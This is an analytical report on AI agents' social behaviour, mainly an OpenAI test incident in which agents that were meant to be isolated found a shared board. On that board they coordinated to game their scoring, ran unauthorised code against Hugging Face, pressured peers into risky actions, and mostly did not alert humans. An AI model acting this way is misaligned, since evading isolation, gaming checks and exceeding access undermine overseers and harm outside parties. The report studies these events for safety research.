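All three large studies found that interaction was shallow. When one agent commented on another's post, the other rarely commented in return. The rate was 1.1% in Li's data, 2.9% in Feng and colleagues' and 3.3% in Zerhoudi and colleagues', compared with at least 20% on most human networks. In 85.6% of the discussions that Zerhoudi and colleagues examined, no comment received a reply.

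Feng and colleagues say that agents actively enforce norms, while Zerhoudi and colleagues found no evidence of enforcement. They differ mostly because Feng and colleagues counted written complaints, whereas Zerhoudi and colleagues looked at votes and found only 1,084 downvotes on 6.7 million comments. Agents evidently complained about spam without downvoting it. The studies also differ on communities. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.5% of the 863 communities they tested mixed nearly every topic, but such a community can still contain one recurring type of post, which was all that Feng and colleagues required.

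Some broad statistics resemble those of human forums. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that a few agents and posts received most of the attention and that interest in posts faded over time much as it does among people. But *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) cautions that several such patterns can arise in almost any network, so they are weak evidence of socialising. A comparison with similar discussions among people would help, and *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) describes the lack of one as its most important gap.

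Lewis gives a more promising example, the spread of the word "isnad", the chain of narrators that Islamic scholars use to judge whether a saying of the Prophet is authentic. Lewis traces its use on Moltbook to AI-Noon, an agent that served a Muslim household and had religious traditions written into its files. Another agent, eudaemon_0, was building a security tool for its owner and applied the idea to checking who had written a piece of software. Other agents then applied it to their own memory files. Excluding writing by AI-Noon and eudaemon_0, 4,618 posts and comments used the word, of which 1,431 named eudaemon_0 and only 34 named AI-Noon.

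The owners' choices explain why AI-Noon knew the concept and why eudaemon_0 was interested in security, but not why so many other agents took up the concept. That makes its spread a good candidate for emergence. However, some owners may have noticed that the word was popular and asked their agents to post about it. Researchers could check whether agents that had read the earlier posts were more likely to use the word than similar agents that had not.

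### What the platform decided in advance

Moltbook's design explains part of the shallow interaction, because its feed largely determined which agents met. In Li's data, 85.9% of first contacts happened when an agent commented on a post with fewer than ten upvotes, which Li takes to mean that the agent had come across a new post in its feed. Only 0.8% of first contacts involved a direct mention.

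The instruction files also favoured brief contact. Until late February, they included guidance that following others should be rare. The checklist had no step for answering replies until March. It also had no step for upvoting, although another file recommended it. The missing upvoting step may be why 97.3% of comments received no upvotes. Every example post in the files used the "general" community, which received 63.4% of all posts.

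Low reciprocity on Moltbook is therefore weak evidence that agents cannot form relationships. In the repeated simulations by Alisch and colleagues, agents with no assigned goal settled into lasting pairs. Moltbook's operators could have tested the effect of its rules by sending a randomly chosen half of the agents a new checklist that told them to return to their discussions. If only those agents began returning, the lack of that instruction would explain much of why they had not done so before.

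## An unplanned case: isolated agents that began to work together

Outside researchers could not see what Moltbook's owners had told their agents. The record is fuller for a series of tests that OpenAI ran in July 2026 to measure its models' hacking ability. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found a shared channel and used it to seek passing scores on tasks, many of which they could not solve as given. They also attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data.

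OpenAI then gave three outside investigators access to the agents' messages and to about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning the agents wrote before acting. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They knew what OpenAI had told the agents, and no prompt had asked the agents to work together.

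### How the group organised itself

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them used the main message board between July 8 and July 13. In the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied, about 90% of the board's users ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public. One agent started the board by posting a request for ideas after concluding that its task was impossible. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, the agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack.

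Most of what they posted was information and questions:

| Kind of post | Number |
|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Files | 5,161 |
| Coordination, such as plans, claims and orders to wait | 3,810 |
| Automated logs | 3,115 |

One agent did much of the organising. It had the same task as the board's founder but a much larger computing budget, so the founder shared its notes with it. The new agent wrote that there were "too many duplicate efforts" and began assigning work. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Its share fell from about 20% on July 9 to about 5% on July 11, as other coordinators took over. These figures are rough because Wijk and colleagues combined two ways of counting assignments.

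Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it to others. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. The coordinator was therefore influential, but it did not run the whole group.

### Rules and conflicts

The agents developed rules for shared work. An agent could post HOLD to ask others to wait, VETO to block a plan or STOP to end an action, and some shared resources had an "owner". In one team, a shared file disappeared and its owner did not respond. A teammate had a spare copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. It looked at how another agent had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

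The rules sometimes restrained the agents. One agent asked the board for permission to email a real person and request access to private data. Another vetoed this as an attempt to manipulate someone outside the test, and the first agent dropped the idea.

The rules sometimes failed. One agent proposed a risky action, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and took their silence as permission. Another discovered that someone had changed its work despite its HOLD, and suspected recklessness or malice. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes a complaint about agents blocking another group's work: "They ignored our pause requests." The agents also misled one another by accident. One thought it had found a pattern in some technical interruptions and persuaded others to hurry, but the interruption it predicted did not come.

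The agents probably did not invent words such as "hold", "veto" and "owner", which human teams use all the time. Their personal inboxes are better evidence of a convention that spread through interaction, because Wijk and colleagues could trace part of its history. One agent created an inbox on July 9, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent found the board too crowded and had the same idea, apparently independently. It told others to leave replies in its inbox, and an agent with the same task did so and later created its own. A fourth agent looked at a third agent's inbox, described it as a new convention and copied it. The investigators counted 19,504 messages that used mailboxes by July 13.

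On Moltbook, Lewis showed that the word "isnad" had spread among agents, but could not rule out that their owners had played a part. In this case, no owner was involved, and the agents' reasoning shows one of them copying another.

### Names, duplicates and impersonation

The agents named themselves, often after their task number, which was a problem when several had the same task. The main coordinator shared a task with the board's founder, so it chose a name that would distinguish the two and referred to the founder as its predecessor. Other agents with the same task added different letters to their shared number. They called one another "exact duplicates" and sometimes formed teams to work on the task.

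This is more than writing "I", because the agents kept track of which messages were their own and which came from a near-copy. After a technical reset erased part of one agent's memory, the agent noted in its reasoning that the board contained messages it had written but did not remember sending. However, names and task numbers may have been enough to tell agents apart. The record does not show that an agent could recognise a copy by its style or behaviour.

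Names were also easy to misuse. On July 13, one agent apologised for accidentally posting under another's name and setting off an unwanted action. Agents then began to add digital signatures, which let others check that two messages came from the same sender. Nineteen agents sent 429 signed messages that day, although at least one recipient seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

The agents' use of "we" is poor evidence of a group identity. One agent that was considering an experiment wrote that "sacrificing now yields oracle for team, but forfeits our chance", where "our" refers to the single agent, not the team. None of the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues quote uses the argument, from the theory of cooperation between copies, that an agent should help because its copy will make the same choice.

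The agents' similarity may still have helped them. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents often understood very short messages that seemed to lack the necessary context. They suggest that the agents could fill in the missing context because they ran on the same or similar models and had similar tasks.

### Agents that risked their own task

Some of the group's experiments could cause the agent running them to fail its own task. The coordinator appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little computing budget left and tried to persuade them to volunteer. Several volunteers' runs crashed or ended early.

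One agent promised to take part in such an experiment and then tried to postpone it by two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its word, arguing that its own score was already lost and that the result would save hundreds of others. The first agent wrote that its gut was against giving up its remaining budget, but that "continuity and fairness says go". It apparently decided to proceed, although the investigators could not confirm that it did.

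Whether this was cooperation in the sense used here depends on what the agents thought they were giving up. Many had found answers by cheating and believed that the scoring system would reject them for it. An agent that expects to fail loses little by volunteering. One agent with a very large budget left reasoned that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero" and that sacrifice was therefore rational.

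An agent with more to lose behaved differently. It was the first to propose one type of experiment, which others tried, but it cancelled its own minutes before submitting its answer. It had estimated that the experiment might have a more than 20% chance of spoiling its result and would be useful in fewer than 5% of cases.

Other agents helped when they had little to gain. *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites an interview in which Cotra said that some agents had solved their tasks legitimately and then helped the group anyway. Poor prospects of solving their own tasks cannot explain why these agents helped.

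Cotra interprets such behaviour as altruism towards peers. Before the investigation, she expected a few separate escapes or a test designed for several agents, and the scale of the collaboration surprised her. She considers the incident far more serious than the single-agent cheating that developers had reported six months earlier, partly because the agents cooperated on long projects. She thinks another jump of this size could lead agents to try to maintain a hidden foothold inside an AI company.

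### The reasons the agents gave

Wijk and colleagues used AI to identify one or more motives in the reasoning of each of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these agents, 97 wanted to learn about or gain access to the scoring system, and 89 wanted to find solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping peers, strengthening the group or returning a favour. The investigators did not check these classifications carefully.

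The agents' interests overlapped a great deal, because a general way to pass would have helped every agent with an impossible task. Posting a discovery also required little of the sender. Much of the activity on the board was therefore closer to coordination than to the self-sacrificing cooperation that a social dilemma tests.

Still, the agents could have free-ridden by leaving the general research to others while they worked on their own tasks. Wijk and colleagues did not notice this, and agents rarely traded favours explicitly. They often joined an existing project without asking whether it would help them. By contrast, o1-mini usually contributed little in the public goods game described earlier. The comparison is loose, because contributing always meant giving something up in that game but usually did not on the board.

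Contact with other agents also changed what some agents were trying to do. OpenAI quotes one that noticed it had diverged from its original task into "swarm/auxiliary" work. Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but a fellow agent told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. One agent that knew the attack was outside its task continued because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part.

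As the attack grew, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board joined it. Each might have pursued the same promising lead alone, so this does not prove that they were following the crowd. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. Some posted their concerns on the board instead.

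### What OpenAI had trained the model to do

The instructions told each agent to solve one task by one specified method, and OpenAI had not provided a way for agents to communicate. The prompt therefore explains why the agents tried to pass, but not why they began to work together. This is the first reason to think the cooperation was emergent.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI writes that it trained the internal research model for "persistence and multiagent collaboration", among other abilities. It also trains its leading models to delegate work to other agents and exchange information with them through an official tool. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that this kind of training might explain why agents followed requests on the board. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover investigating this possibility.

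Similar boards had appeared before. On May 12, during training, an agent that could not get a file left a note asking other agents for it. The next day, other agents found such notes and began writing their own. OpenAI believes that the habit grew out of training with the official tool, and found that later training had reinforced the use of improvised channels. Over one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious forms, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

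In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the system that carried the earlier board, erasing its messages. Agents created a new board two days later. They could no longer learn from the old posts, but the research model had trained while the old board existed, and what it learned remained in its parameters. Agents had also started another, less popular board about five hours before the main one, which the main board's founder did not know about. These repeated starts suggest a stable tendency in the model rather than one agent's chance idea.

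The tasks encouraged this tendency. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had already solved. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board.

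By the standard used here, the agents' readiness to seek out other agents was at least partly designed, because OpenAI's training rewarded collaboration and then reinforced improvised collaboration, though OpenAI had not intended this result. The spread of inboxes is a better candidate for emergence, because no one is known to have specified it and agents copied the inboxes from one another. The division of labour falls between the two, because nobody assigned the roles in advance, but the model had learned to delegate and the main coordinator had an unusually large budget.

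### Why an agent might sacrifice its score

Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University, has offered three hypotheses for why the agents put themselves at risk, according to i24NEWS's *AI Agents Are Learning To Work Together* (2026).

One possible explanation is sycophancy. Developers train models to be helpful and agreeable, so an agent may give in when others keep pressing it. This fits the volunteers that recruiters had to persuade, but not the agents that began risky experiments on their own initiative and described them as altruistic.

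Another possible explanation is that the agents were imitating human writing, which contains many stories of solidarity and self-sacrifice. These stories may well have shaped how the agents justified their choices. But as with the models' talk about consciousness, imitation alone cannot explain why one model would do this more readily than another.

Rubin's remaining explanation is multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which training rewards several agents for a shared result. The LessWrong post develops this idea. Suppose five agents each receive one point for every correct answer that anyone in the group gives. If one agent gives up its own correct answer and this lets two others answer correctly, each agent's reward rises by one point, so training reinforces the sacrifice. If each agent received points only for its own correct answers, the agent making the sacrifice would lose a point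 and gain nothing.

The post argues that ordinary training in delegation would not be enough, because an assistant that submits no answer of its own has no score to give up. In the July tests, the agents did not share a score either. On this account, they did what had worked in training even though it was no longer rewarded.

OpenAI has used team rewards before, including in the hide-and-seek experiment. It confirms that it trained the research model to collaborate, but at its request the published investigation omits some details of the model's training, so outsiders cannot check whether the model trained with shared rewards.

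A commenter on the post proposes a different mechanism. A model that learns to carry out subtasks for a coordinating agent may come to follow whatever instructions it finds around it, much as ants follow chemical trails. It could then sacrifice its score even if it was never trained on group rewards. Under this explanation, sacrifice should depend mainly on how strongly others ask for it, whereas under the post's explanation it should depend on how much the agent expects the group to gain. The commenter acknowledges that the incident contains examples of both.

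OpenAI could test these explanations in a sealed environment by varying the pressure from recruiters and the benefit to the group one at a time. It could also compare the research model with versions trained without other agents or, if OpenAI used shared rewards, without those rewards.

### Limits of the evidence

The incident had no matched control group of agents working on the same tasks without a channel, and nobody has reported how a version of the model without collaboration training would have behaved. The July tests do not allow even an imperfect comparison like the one Anthropic made between bug-hunting agents with and without a shared forum.

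The number of agents also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. As in Emergence World, the agents could influence one another, so they were not 1,200 independent cases. Most also ran on the same model. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that misaligned behaviour may be correlated across instances of a model. If it is, hundreds of agents may do the same thing because they share one flaw.

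The basic facts about the board are fairly secure. Wijk and colleagues traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to agents in their data. Their account of what the agents meant is less certain. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they relied on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. These analysis agents produced over a thousand pages, made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. The investigators worry that this may have made the group seem more impressive and coordinated than it was. They also could not rule out that the analysis agents had lied. OpenAI allowed the investigators only 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so many of the published thoughts are paraphrases.

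Popular accounts have gone further than the evidence. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold the events as the rise and fall of successive AI "civilisations", which Ann Dooms, a professor at the Belgian university VUB, describes as anthropomorphic. "Civilisation" suggests a lasting society with aims of its own, but the main board was active for only a few days in the period that Wijk and colleagues studied, and most of its users began with the same practical problem.

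It is also unclear how much the coordination helped the agents. Wijk and colleagues believe the group achieved things that even a long-running single agent probably could not have. Their claim is most convincing for experiments whose results appeared only after the volunteer's run had ended, so only other agents could see them. But the investigators concede that they would need more experiments to judge how difficult the other achievements were, and that some of the coordination may have distracted the agents from their goal.

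By July 13, the group had still not found a general way to pass. It did not need one, because the agents had misunderstood how OpenAI would score them and were trying to defeat a check that did not exist. Many could have passed days earlier by submitting the answers they already had.
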